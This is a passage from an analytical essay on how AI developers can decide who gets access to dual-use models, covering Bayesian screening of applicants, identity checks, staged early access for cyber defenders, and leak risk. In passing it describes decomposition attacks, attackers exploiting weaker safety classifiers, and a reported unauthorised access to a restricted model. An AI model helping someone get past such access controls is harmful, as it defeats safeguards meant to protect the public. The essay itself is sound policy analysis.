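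The developer also has to make the commitment believable, for example by publishing the rule and letting an outsider check for private exceptions. It can still change the rule for everyone because of new evidence, which is different from waiving it for one applicant with a sympathetic story. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within weeks of launch, and a developer that could not do this would keep refusing people after learning that it had no good reason to. A developer can also announce beforehand what evidence would lead it to change the rule.

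## How much does partial knowledge of users change the case?

In the calculations so far, the developer knew nothing about any applicant, so it treated them all alike. Real developers can usually learn something about applicants, for instance from a passport, an employer's email address or a year of past requests. Screening means using such evidence to decide who gets access. The evidence seldom proves that someone is a misuser, but it can change the probability of misuse enough to reverse the decision.

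### Updating the odds

If 100 of 1,000,000 applicants are misusers, the odds that a randomly chosen applicant is one are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the odds after the developer has found out something new about an applicant:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is the share of misusers who would show it divided by the share of legitimate users who would. Suppose 40% of legitimate users can give a hospital email address but 4% of misusers can. The ratio is 1/10, so the odds that an applicant with such an address is a misuser are a tenth of what they were before the address was known. Evidence equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

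The test for open access also works for a single applicant, with p, the probability that she is a misuser, in place of the base rate m. Written in terms of odds, it becomes

p / (1 − p) < B / H

The left side is the odds that she is a misuser, so the developer should give her access when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio is less than B/H.

### Screening a million applicants

In the original example, each legitimate user would prevent $100 of losses and each of the 100 misusers would cause $1 million of losses. B/H is therefore 1 to 10,000, and the prior odds of misuse are very slightly higher. Suppose the developer has a check that 95% of legitimate users and 10% of misusers pass. The likelihood ratio for misuse is 10/95 for a user who passes and 90/5, or 18, for one who fails.

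| Result | Legitimate users | Misusers | Odds of misuse | Net effect of giving access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 949,905 | 10 | About 1 to 95,000 | Gain of $84.99 million |
| Fail | 49,995 | 90 | About 1 to 556 | Loss of $85 million |

The developer should admit users who pass and refuse the rest. This policy gains $84.99 million, while refusing everyone gains nothing and open access loses $10,000. But 99.8% of the people who fail are still legitimate users. Their complaints will sound as reasonable as they would under a blanket refusal, though there will be only a twentieth as many.

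If there are 1,000 misusers, the 100 who pass cause $100 million of losses, while the legitimate users who pass prevent only $94.9 million. Screening then causes a net loss of about $5.1 million, so refusing everyone is again better. With these pass rates, screening is the best choice when there are between about 6 and 949 misusers per million applicants. It is better to admit everyone below that range, where even the people who fail are safe enough, and to refuse everyone above it, where even those who pass are too risky.

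Anderljung and Hazell's ratios can mislead a developer here because they compare the check only with open access, and the developer also has to compare it with refusing everyone. The check removes 90% of misuse and 5% of legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 18. With 1,000 misusers, the Value Ratio is about 10. The product of the two ratios is about 180, far above 1, which favors the check over open access, which would have lost $900 million.

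A second check helps only if it catches misusers whom the first one missed. If it has the same pass rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, only 10 of the 1,000 misusers pass both, and the loss becomes a gain of about $80 million. But if the 100 who passed the first check used stolen identities, they may well pass the second the same way. The second check would then turn away only legitimate users, and the loss would grow to about $9.8 million.

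### Knowing the population and knowing the person

Learning the base rate and learning about individual applicants can be worth very different amounts. Consider again the developer that thinks 50 and 200 misusers equally likely:

| What the developer learns | Best rule | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse everyone | $0 |
| The number of misusers | Open access if 50, refuse everyone if 200 | $25 million |
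| Each applicant's result on the check | Admit those who pass | $82.5 million |
| Both | Admit those who pass | $82.5 million |

A developer without a check would gain $25 million from knowing the number of misusers, but a developer with the check would gain nothing, because it would admit those who pass in either case. This changes if the possible numbers are further apart. If 100 and 2,000 misusers are equally likely, the developer should refuse everyone even with the check, because the expected harm is too large. Knowing the number would then be worth about $42 million, because the developer could admit those who pass the check when there are only 100 misusers.

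The check is a poor way to estimate the number of misusers. The developer would see 50,085 failures with 100 misusers and 50,850 with 1,000, and in both cases almost all the users who fail are legitimate. If its estimate of the share of legitimate users who fail were off by even a little less than a tenth of a percentage point, it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### When can't information hurt?

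In the example, the check was worth $84.99 million with 100 misusers and nothing with 1,000. Its value was never negative, because the developer could ignore a check that didn't help. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general version of this in the early 1950s. One source of evidence is more informative than another, in his sense, if a person could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. His theorem shows that someone who uses evidence correctly never does worse on average with the more informative source, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever decision they face.

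"Correctly" here means updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choosing the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can hurt somebody who follows another rule, and *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that a person who overreacts to evidence may do worse with it than without it. A company makes this mistake if it admits everyone who passes its check without considering the base rate of misusers. With 1,000 misusers, this policy costs the company $5.1 million more than having no check at all.

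The theorem also assumes that the evidence doesn't change what other people do. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes Blackwell's setting as one agent playing against Nature. Nature doesn't react to what the agent learns, but misusers can read the application form and change their answers. Trying to look like a legitimate user in order to pass screening is called mimicry.

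Suppose there are 500 misusers. At the original pass rates, screening gains about $45 million. Then misusers learn what the check looks for, and half of them pass instead of a tenth. A developer that notices will refuse everyone and gain nothing from the check, but one that still believes the old pass rate will keep screening and lose $155 million. Screening here stops being worthwhile once more than 19% of misusers pass, so the developer has to keep measuring the pass rate after launch, even though it then learns little about the misusers it admitted.

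*In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that extra information can leave a player strictly worse off when the other player responds to it, as happened to the hospital analyst who learned which server was infected. According to *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), in games where one player sends messages to another, committing in advance to a response guarantees that extra information won't do this harm. That gives a developer another reason to set its screening rule in advance and stick to it.

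*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pretend to belong to a group and others who try to catch them. In this model, if detection is moderately accurate, there may be little mimicry even when the stakes are very high. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the checkers care about catching impostors, not on how much the impostors want to succeed.

Suppose the developer can investigate an applicant for $90, catches an impostor 90% of the time, and prevents $1 million of losses each time. Investigating pays for itself if more than 1 applicant in 10,000 is an impostor. If the share of impostors rises above that, the developer investigates everybody, and posing as a legitimate user stops being worthwhile. If the share falls below that, the developer stops investigating, and posing becomes attractive again. The share therefore stays near 1 in 10,000, provided that impostors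 lose something when the developer catches them.

### What does it cost to look legitimate?

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how education can show employers which workers are productive, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive workers find it easier to get. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Michigan, gives an example in which a firm pays designers 18 if they have a qualification and 9 if they don't. A qualification of level e costs a good designer e²/2 and a weaker one 3e²/2. The qualification separates the two groups only if the firm asks for a level between about 2.5 and 4.2. Below that range, weaker designers get it too, because the extra pay of 9 covers their cost, and above it, even good designers don't bother.

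The same condition applies to access. A check separates the two types only if passing costs misusers more than access is worth to them and costs legitimate users less than access is worth to them. The cost for a misuser includes the risk of punishment. The figures below are invented:

| Applicant | Access is worth | Passing costs | Worth applying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest consultant | $2,000 | $100 of her time | Yes |
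| Petty criminal using his own name | $5,000 | $10,000, from a 20% chance of a $50,000 penalty | No |
| Petty criminal using a stolen account | $5,000 | $500 to buy the account | Yes |
| State using a front company | $50 million | $1 million to set up the company | Yes |

An identity check works well against a petty criminal who has to use his own name. It deters him because the police could find him, and it is only a small burden on a legitimate user such as a consultant.

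The check is of little use if a misuser can buy a stolen account, because the real owner has already passed it. The developer has to make accounts harder to steal. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026), individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device since September. An attacker who has stolen a password can't copy that passkey. This raises the price of a stolen account, but the developer still doesn't learn what the real owner wants to do.

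The state is the hardest case. Raising the cost of passing to $50 million for everybody would keep out the state, but also every honest consultant. The developer needs to ask for something that a real institution can easily show and that is hard to fake, such as ten years of published research. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for people who use biological AI tools. It acknowledges that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, but adds that banks have found ways to detect such actors behind complicated ownership structures.

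The misusers who pass are therefore likely to be the most capable, which a pass rate doesn't show. In the example with 100 misusers, suppose 90 are petty criminals who would cause $100,000 of losses each, and the other 10 work for states and would cause $9.1 million each. The total is still $100 million. If the check stops all the petty criminals and none of the others, it still passes 10% of misusers, but it prevents only 9% of the harm. Its net gain falls from $84.99 million to about $4 million.

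### Wybitul's access controls

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how a developer could combine what it knows about a user with what the user is asking for. One example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system may need the answer. If a model answers every such question, an attacker can break a harmful project into a series of innocent-looking requests, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack.

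His system works in four steps:

1. Before launch, the developer and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and decide what proof each category requires. In his illustration, basic biology requires none, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
2. When a user asks something, the system classifies the answer as the model writes it.
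3. If the answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user has the right credentials.
4. If she does, she gets the answer. If not, the system stops the model and tells her which proof she would need. When the classification is uncertain, it might let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before she sees it.

Requiring a credential makes decomposition attacks harder, because even the small questions then need one, however they are worded. It may also be cheap, since Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. Checking a million applicants would then cost under $2 million, far less than the $84.99 million in the example. But an identity check alone may be much less accurate than the check assumed there.

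Wybitul argues that the system is a strict improvement if it covers only requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal, and safety need not suffer if the proof is strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. The argument holds for users, but deterring most adversaries may not be enough to preserve safety. With 1,000 misusers, a check that stopped 90% of them still changed the result from zero to a loss.

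If developers require verification for requests that models currently answer, they have to weigh the inconvenience to users. Wybitul considers a very crude version that would require verification for every question about pathogens. He searched the topics of a million anonymised Claude conversations for keywords and estimated that the requirement would affect 0.85% of requests. For comparison, he cites a safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But the share of requests affected doesn't measure their value, since they could include most of what a virologist uses the model for. The conversations also came from the Free and Pro versions of Claude's own app, so they may not represent laboratories that connect to the model in other ways.

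The proposal remains untested at its most important points. Wybitul suggests three ways to classify answers, and nobody has validated any of them for sorting knowledge by risk:

- The developer could train a separate model for each level of access. An unauthorised user could not extract restricted knowledge from a model that never had it, but the developer might have to maintain dozens of models.
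- It could store each restricted subject in its own module within one model. An attacker who stopped the module from switching on would also lose the knowledge in it. This idea is entirely theoretical.
- It could use a separate classifier, as developers already do. The classifier is often less capable than the model it watches, and attackers can exploit the difference.

It is also unclear whether all harmful knowledge can be divided this way, since some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work needs too. Wybitul doesn't measure how many misusers would obtain the credentials, and the likelihood ratio depends on that number.

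### Which evidence is worth collecting?

Applicants' statements about their purpose are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are very weak evidence on their own. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' preferences don't depend directly on the signals, so lying carries no more direct penalty than telling the truth. If misusers claim a harmless purpose as often as legitimate users do, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which people send the same message whatever their type and the receiver ignores it.

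A stated purpose is more useful when the developer can compare it with what the user does. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who says she is developing an influenza vaccine. If she generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, a reviewer can see why. If a user who said he was analysing mitochondrial genomes does the same, the reviewer has a reason to look more closely.

#### Identity

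Banks developed know-your-customer checks to verify who their clients are and to turn away people under sanctions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out the computing power for advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend such checks for users of dual-use models. They argue that the checks deter misusers and make it harder for people the developer has removed to return under a new name.

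These are good reasons to check identity, but they concern what a person expects to happen after misuse, and a passport doesn't show what that person intends to do. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for deciding which biological requests a model should refuse, lists the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to tiered access, along with shared credentials and spoofing. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest keeping safeguards for new anonymous accounts and removing them for business customers. That policy would have removed the safeguards for the criminals who used a company's stolen key for three weeks.

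Tools for faking an identity are also getting better. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes face-swapping models that can impersonate a customer during a live video check, and generated faces that pass as real. If misusers can buy such tools cheaply, a larger share of them will pass even if the check stays the same.

Identity checks may also fail some groups of honest people more often than others. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) studied blind and partially sighted Americans who had to prove their identity to government services. The researchers analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, many of whom couldn't take the required selfie or photograph a document without help, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems*. Some used telephone verification instead, which an impostor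 with a cloned voice may be able to pass. In such a case, the check turns away some honest people and sends others through a weaker route that misusers can also take.

Established systems also fail in simpler ways. A US airport security audit found that some workers received badges before their background checks were complete and that screeners used inaccurate identity information, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*.

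Nationality is easy to read from a passport but is weak evidence of misuse. If 70% of legitimate applicants and 90% of misusers were foreign, being foreign would raise the odds of misuse by a factor of only 1.3. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the more powerful model it is built on. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says was to ensure compliance. Setting up a way to check users takes time, so a developer without one may be unable to apply a rule that covers only some users.

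#### Affiliation

An employer or university knows far more about a person than a developer can learn from a form. Feldman and colleagues therefore want researchers to apply through their institution, which confirms who they are and what they are working on. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts and asks more of them for more dangerous models. An institution that repeatedly vouches for misusers can lose access for all its staff, and developers could share lists of those they have excluded. These measures give institutions a reason to be careful and make a false affiliation harder to obtain than a false statement of purpose.

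Whether verifying users works for AI models is mostly unknown. *BioTIER* notes that other fields verify users by affiliation but that nobody has systematically done so for AI and biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that cloud providers verify customers inconsistently and that no binding rules exist for verifying access to models.

#### Behaviour over time

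Users' behaviour is harder to fake than what they say about themselves, because a misuser eventually has to ask for what they want. Irregular suggests looking at how long somebody has used the model and how their requests have developed. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploits is more worrying than a user with years of defensive research. The age of the flaw also matters, because an exploit for a flaw that became public yesterday is more dangerous than one for an old flaw that most organisations have repaired.

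Small signals can add up. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of legitimate users in any month and 5% of misusers, and flags in different months are independent. Each flag then multiplies the odds that a user is a misuser by 5. For somebody who passed the original check, those odds start at about 1 to 95,000 and rise to 1 to 19,000 after one flag and 1 to 3,800 after two. With B/H at 1 to 10,000, the developer should tolerate one flag but not two. In practice it would want a person to review the account first, as Feldman and colleagues recommend, since most people with two flags would still be legitimate.

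A clean record is much weaker evidence. Each month without a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a misuser by only 0.96, so a full year lowers them by less than 40%. A patient misuser can behave well for a year, and the developer learns about behaviour only after giving some access. A clean record is therefore most useful when the developer can start users with access to modest capabilities and let them earn access to stronger ones.

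### Privacy, independents and insiders

A developer that verifies users also learns who asked each question. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and a list of security researchers and the flaws they are investigating would be valuable to an attacker. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover this risk because it concerns only the decisions people make with information, not the harm from collecting it.

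Some of the harm is avoidable. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) describes credentials that a person can present repeatedly without anyone being able to link the uses, for example because each version works only once. A user could prove that she has a biosafety certificate without giving her name. But the developer could then no longer follow her behaviour over time without another way of connecting her sessions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), by contrast, would make every use of the most capable models traceable to an accountable party. A developer can't give users complete privacy and also keep a complete record of their behaviour, and it seems reasonable to ask for a fuller record only where H is very large.

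Checks based on affiliation also exclude people who work alone. Feldman and colleagues think this matters little in biology, because a person without an institution has little reason to design dangerous pathogens and would usually need a laboratory to use the design. That argument is much weaker in cybersecurity, where an independent researcher with a laptop can find and report a serious flaw.

They would let institutions sponsor outsiders, and they treat a refusal to sponsor somebody as a sign of risk. But a sponsor risks its own access and may gain nothing from the outsider's work, so it has a reason to refuse honest people too. In the example, turning away the 49,995 legitimate users who fail the check costs the developer only $5 million in lost benefit. If they were mostly independent researchers who would each have prevented $1,000 of losses, the cost would be $50 million.

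Some applicants who fail should still get access. The highest acceptable odds of misuse, B/H, depend on the applicant. For somebody who maintains a widely used program and would prevent $5,000 of losses, they are 1 to 200. The odds that a person who fails is a misuser are about 1 to 556, which is below that limit, so the developer should still admit her. But it needs evidence of her importance that a misuser can't easily fake, such as a public record of repairs. To offset a failure, an average applicant would need evidence at least 18 times as common among legitimate users as among misusers, which a persuasive letter of appeal won't provide.

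A scientist with a genuine university post may still decide to misuse a model, and Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this insider problem. Monitoring may catch the scientist, but not reliably if the misuse is slow and stays close to their declared research.

Even a few insiders can limit what screening achieves. If there are 1,000 misusers and a tenth of them are insiders who pass every check, these 100 would cause $100 million of losses, while all 999,000 legitimate users together would prevent $99.9 million. Stricter checks on identity or affiliation could then never make access worthwhile, however many outsiders they stopped. The developer would have to reduce what verified users can do. *BioTIER* recommends this for requests about the most dangerous pathogens, which it would keep restricted even for verified researchers.

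## Does giving defenders the model first solve the problem?

A developer that can't reliably keep misusers out may still be able to delay them. Under staged access, it gives a model to selected defenders before wider release, so they can fix flaws while attackers have only older tools. Those fixes remain in place after attackers get the same model, so defenders can keep some of the benefit of their head start. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the broader approach of shaping access to favour defenders "differential access".

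Software companies already rely on head starts, because researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately and often give the company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that this head start protects users less when an attacker can find the same flaw cheaply with AI. They propose giving defenders early access to the AI model, and they use game theory to work out how long that access should last before others get the model.

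### The race between patch and exploit

The game has a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by committing to a window, W. The defender gets the new AI model immediately and the attacker gets it W rounds later. A round is roughly a week, and the game lasts 48 rounds. If W is 0, both get the model at once. The developer can instead choose an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model.

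The defender and the attacker then race to deal with the same flaws. Each can attempt one step on one flaw per round.

- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
- The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, which he can then use in every remaining round. Once a patch has shipped, he can also compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and build an exploit from that, even if he never found the flaw himself.

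An attempt either succeeds or fails, and a player who fails can try again in the next round. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. For the other steps, the chance of success depends on the AI model:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a shipped patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
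| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

After a patch ships, about 11% of users install it each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. An exploit does one unit of damage per week if nobody has the patch, and proportionally less as more people install it.

A step with a 22% chance of success takes 1/0.22, or about 4.5 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps shows how long each side needs for a single flaw. The last column gives the damage if both sides take exactly their average time and the attacker uses his exploit every week until everyone has the patch. (This is a rough calculation from the success rates, and it leaves out exploits built from patches.)

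| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 6.0 |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 7.6 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 3.1 |
| Only the attacker | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 10.6 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0, so the attacker's lead grows. On these figures, refusing everyone results in less damage than public release, and giving the model to the defender alone results in much less damage than either.

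Even then, some damage remains because patches spread slowly. If users installed them within three weeks instead of nine, damage would fall from 3.1 to about 0.4 when only the defender has the model, and from 7.6 to 4.6 when the attacker has it too. A developer could therefore get more from a head start by also helping users install patches sooner.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to having fewer steps to complete, but the lead also depends on the success rates. With their rates for GPT-4o, the oldest model they consider, an attacker would need 39 weeks on average and a defender would need 35. The attacker is faster only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

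### How long should the window be?

The developer in the game wants to protect the defender but loses something for every week that it withholds the model. Its payoff is

U = u − cW

where u is the defender's welfare and c is the weekly cost of delay. Welfare is always negative here, because it consists of the damage from attacks plus a small charge for each step the defender attempts. Landolt and colleagues set both c and that charge to 0.05, or a twentieth of the damage that an exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch. They solve the game for every possible window, working backwards from the last round, and choose the one with the highest payoff.

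The researchers first gave the attacker and defender the same model. When they upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When they gave the defender Mythos Preview and left the attacker with Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

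For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best window was 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, it raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The delay subtracted 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 from the developer's payoff, leaving a net gain of 2.28. A longer window would add little, since the defender gains only 3.75 even when the attacker stays on Opus 4.6.

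First access predictably helps the defender in this game. An attacker with a better model can always choose to do nothing in some rounds, so having the model never leaves him worse off. Because the game is zero-sum, his having it never leaves her better off. A window of first access therefore can't be worse for her than public release, leaving aside the downsides of delay. The calculation adds an estimate of how much she gains.

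### How far can we trust the 24 weeks?

Nobody has measured the success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and other evidence. This is an easy way to turn benchmark scores into inputs for the game, but the five experts may share the same mistakes because one model played them all.

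To test how much the estimates matter, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four steps between successive models, using the spread of the panel's answers. A window for defenders was the best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. The result holds despite disagreement within the panel, but these percentages aren't the probability that staged access is the best policy, because they don't account for errors shared by the whole panel or errors in the game itself. The draws also varied each rate independently, so they rarely cover a case where the panel has underestimated every attacking ability at once.

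Those tests used one flaw, whereas the 24-week result used two. With one flaw, the median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks and the average gain was 2.17, so adding a second flaw doubled the window. The calculations grow so quickly as flaws are added that Landolt and colleagues allow at most three, but Mozilla reportedly used Mythos Preview to repair 271 in Firefox alone. The best window for software with hundreds of flaws could be very different from 24 weeks.

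The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay was best. The window shrinks as the cost rises. The developer in the game also counts every loss to the defender as its own. Giving those losses half as much weight would have the same effect as doubling the cost of delay, so the developer would choose the same window or a shorter one.

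The spread of patches is the only part of the game tied to real time. Landolt and colleagues base it on the average time the software sector takes to fix a flaw, about 63 days, but they treat this average as the time until everyone has the patch. If equal numbers of users install a patch each week for nine weeks, the average user waits only half that long. Real patches may therefore spread more slowly than those in the game, which would give attackers longer to use an exploit.

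Landolt and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes her stronger than any real defender. The attacker is more aggressive than most criminals because he cares only about doing damage and loses nothing by attacking. They seem right to conclude that the game supports giving defenders first access but not a precise duration for it.

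In the sensitivity tests, the defender's success at testing and writing patches had the largest effect on both her welfare and the attacker's success. If a developer gives partners a model that is excellent at finding flaws but little help in repairing them, it may therefore be neglecting the work that matters most.

### What happens if the model leaks?

In the game, the attacker can't use the new model until the window closes, but a real developer can't be sure of that. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later. It had not used the model for cyberattacks,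 and Anthropic said it was investigating. This leak may have done no harm, but attackers could have got in the same way.

Landolt and colleagues don't model leaks, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the attacker gets the model in the first week and both sides know it, the race is the same as under public release. The defender gains nothing from the window, and the developer still pays 1.2 if it withholds the model from everyone else for 24 weeks. If q is the chance of such a leak, the window is better than public release when

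3.48(1 − q) > 1.2

This holds as long as q is below about 65%, so staged access in this game can tolerate a considerable risk of leaks. A later leak does less harm because defenders have already had time to repair flaws, and a developer that discovers a leak can end the window early. A leak to one forum also doesn't reach every attacker. But the first people to obtain a secret model may well be the most capable attackers, who would do the most harm with it.

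Adding partners increases the risk of a leak. If each partner has an independent 2% chance of leaking the model immediately, the chance that at least one does so is 64% with 50 partners and 98% with 200. But with very few partners, much of the world's software goes unexamined. A developer can ease this trade-off by keeping the model on its own servers and monitoring how partners use it.

#### A misuser among the partners

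A misuser who gets in as a partner is more dangerous during the window than after it, because most victims don't have the model yet. According to the table of average times, the attacker would be 6.1 weeks ahead of the defender on a flaw in software that no partner is examining, compared with 3.1 weeks under public release. Exclusive access therefore raises H, the average harm that a misuser causes.

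B also rises if the developer chooses its partners well, since one company's patch may protect millions of people. Suppose a legitimate partner prevents $10 million of losses and a misuser in the same position causes $100 million. The break-even share of misusers, B/(B + H), is then 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in the example with a million applicants. Giving access to a few carefully chosen partners can easily pass this test even though open access fails it. (The dollar amounts are invented.)

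The average user's intentions matter less if one misuser could cause a catastrophe. Partners given early access have many employees and contractors, any of whom might misuse the model or sell access to it. A developer that has checked only a partner's identity doesn't know how many people can use the model.

### Attackers who don't need a leak

An attacker can also wait for another developer to release a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this possibility in a different calculation. He assumes that defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate of μ per year and that attackers obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, by theft, a rival's release or other means. If the window lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish before attackers obtain a substitute and before public release is

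μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed, and the rest accounts for the deadline. The table applies the formula to several cases:

| Defenders need, on average | Attackers need, on average | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 weeks | 55 weeks | 24 weeks | 58% |
| 21 weeks | 13 weeks | 24 weeks | 37% |
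| 2 years | 13 weeks | 1 year | 11% |

The last row is Commey's example of a window that looks generous but achieves almost nothing. Extending it forever would barely help, because defenders would still win only one time in nine. A developer in this position should help its partners work faster or bring in faster ones, instead of delaying release further.

Commey cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 24-week window is about five and a half months, so attackers might be able to download a similar model at about the time the window closes.

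But an average lag doesn't show how long a particular model will stay ahead. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares results from a US government test of how well models build exploits. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from China, came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored 21.4, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, publicly available with restrictions on risky uses, scored 40.7. Defenders with early access still had a large advantage over people with other models, but its size changed as other models came out. Landolt and colleagues have the attacker use Opus 4.6 until the window closes, although Anthropic released two newer public models within eight weeks of announcing Mythos Preview.

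Commey also compares more policies than Landolt and colleagues do, calculating which of four does best under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication of the weights with built-in safeguards does best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey warns that these shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. Still, early access looks less dominant when the calculation includes substitutes and the wider benefits of public access. He doesn't model leaks from partners either, which would make early access look worse.

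### Defenders who have to wait

In the game by Landolt and colleagues, one defender represents everyone who needs protection, and she always gets the model immediately. In practice, staged access leaves out most defenders. The consultant who wants to search a hospital's software would probably have to wait with the public.

How much the consultant loses depends on who makes the hospital's software. If the hospital uses an operating system from one of the partners, it gets the partner's patches without having the model. If the software was written for the hospital alone, no partner is likely to look at it. The consultant has to search it with older tools until the early-access period ends, when she and the attackers get the model at the same time. For that software, the developer has only delayed the attacker's 3.1-week lead.

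Partners' patches can also put the hospital at risk, because an attacker can use a released patch to build an exploit against anyone who hasn't installed it. In the game, up to 54% of the attacker's exploits come from patches when there are two flaws and users install patches slowly, but none do when users install them quickly. A partner that suddenly releases hundreds of patches may protect large companies with automatic updates while giving attackers more ways into a hospital that has to test each update first.

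Giving defenders the model first isn't enough on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations with weaker security, notes that favourable results for defenders assume that companies invest in defence. Early evidence is encouraging for software makers. Mosk finds that attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws in Glasswing firms' products, but he couldn't observe whether users installed the patches.

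A developer could reduce these problems by admitting defenders in stages, starting with the large software makers, then the people who maintain open-source programs, then hospitals and their consultants. Each stage would protect more systems but also let in more possible misusers. Commey recommends tying the schedule to results, such as how many tested patches partners have shipped and how many open-source programs they have covered. This is better than a fixed date if the developer can verify the results, because a 24-week window could close before the patches are ready.

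### Staging as a way to learn

Staged access might be worthwhile even if it gave defenders no head start, because the developer could learn from the first stage before deciding on wider release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this in a two-period model. In the first period, a developer releases an algorithm to some or all users. In the second, it can expand access or withdraw the algorithm based on what it has learned.

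Suppose each of a million possible users would gain $10 per period. The harm to other people is either $4 or $20 per user, with equal probability, so the expected harm is $12. Releasing the algorithm to everyone in the first period would lose an expected $2 million, while a trial with 1,000 users would lose only $2,000. If the trial reveals the true harm, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone in the second period when the harm is $4, gaining $6 million, and withdraw it when the harm is $20. The expected gain in the second period is therefore $3 million.

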